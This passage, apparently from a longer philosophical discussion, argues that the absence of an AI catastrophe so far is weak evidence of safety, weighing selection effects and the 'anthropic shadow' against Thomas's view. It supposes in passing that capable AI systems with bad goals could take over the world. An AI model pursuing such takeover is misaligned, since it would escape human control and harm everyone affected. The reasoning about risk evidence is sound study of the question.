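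The lack of an AI catastrophe so far would be weak evidence of safety even without a selection effect. A system too weak to take over the world will fail to do so whether or not its goals are good, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. As systems become more capable, their good behaviour will be more informative, but the worst failures will also be less likely to leave anyone to study them. On Thomas's view, people who survive could still count their survival as evidence of low risk, but a believer in the anthropic shadow would disagree.
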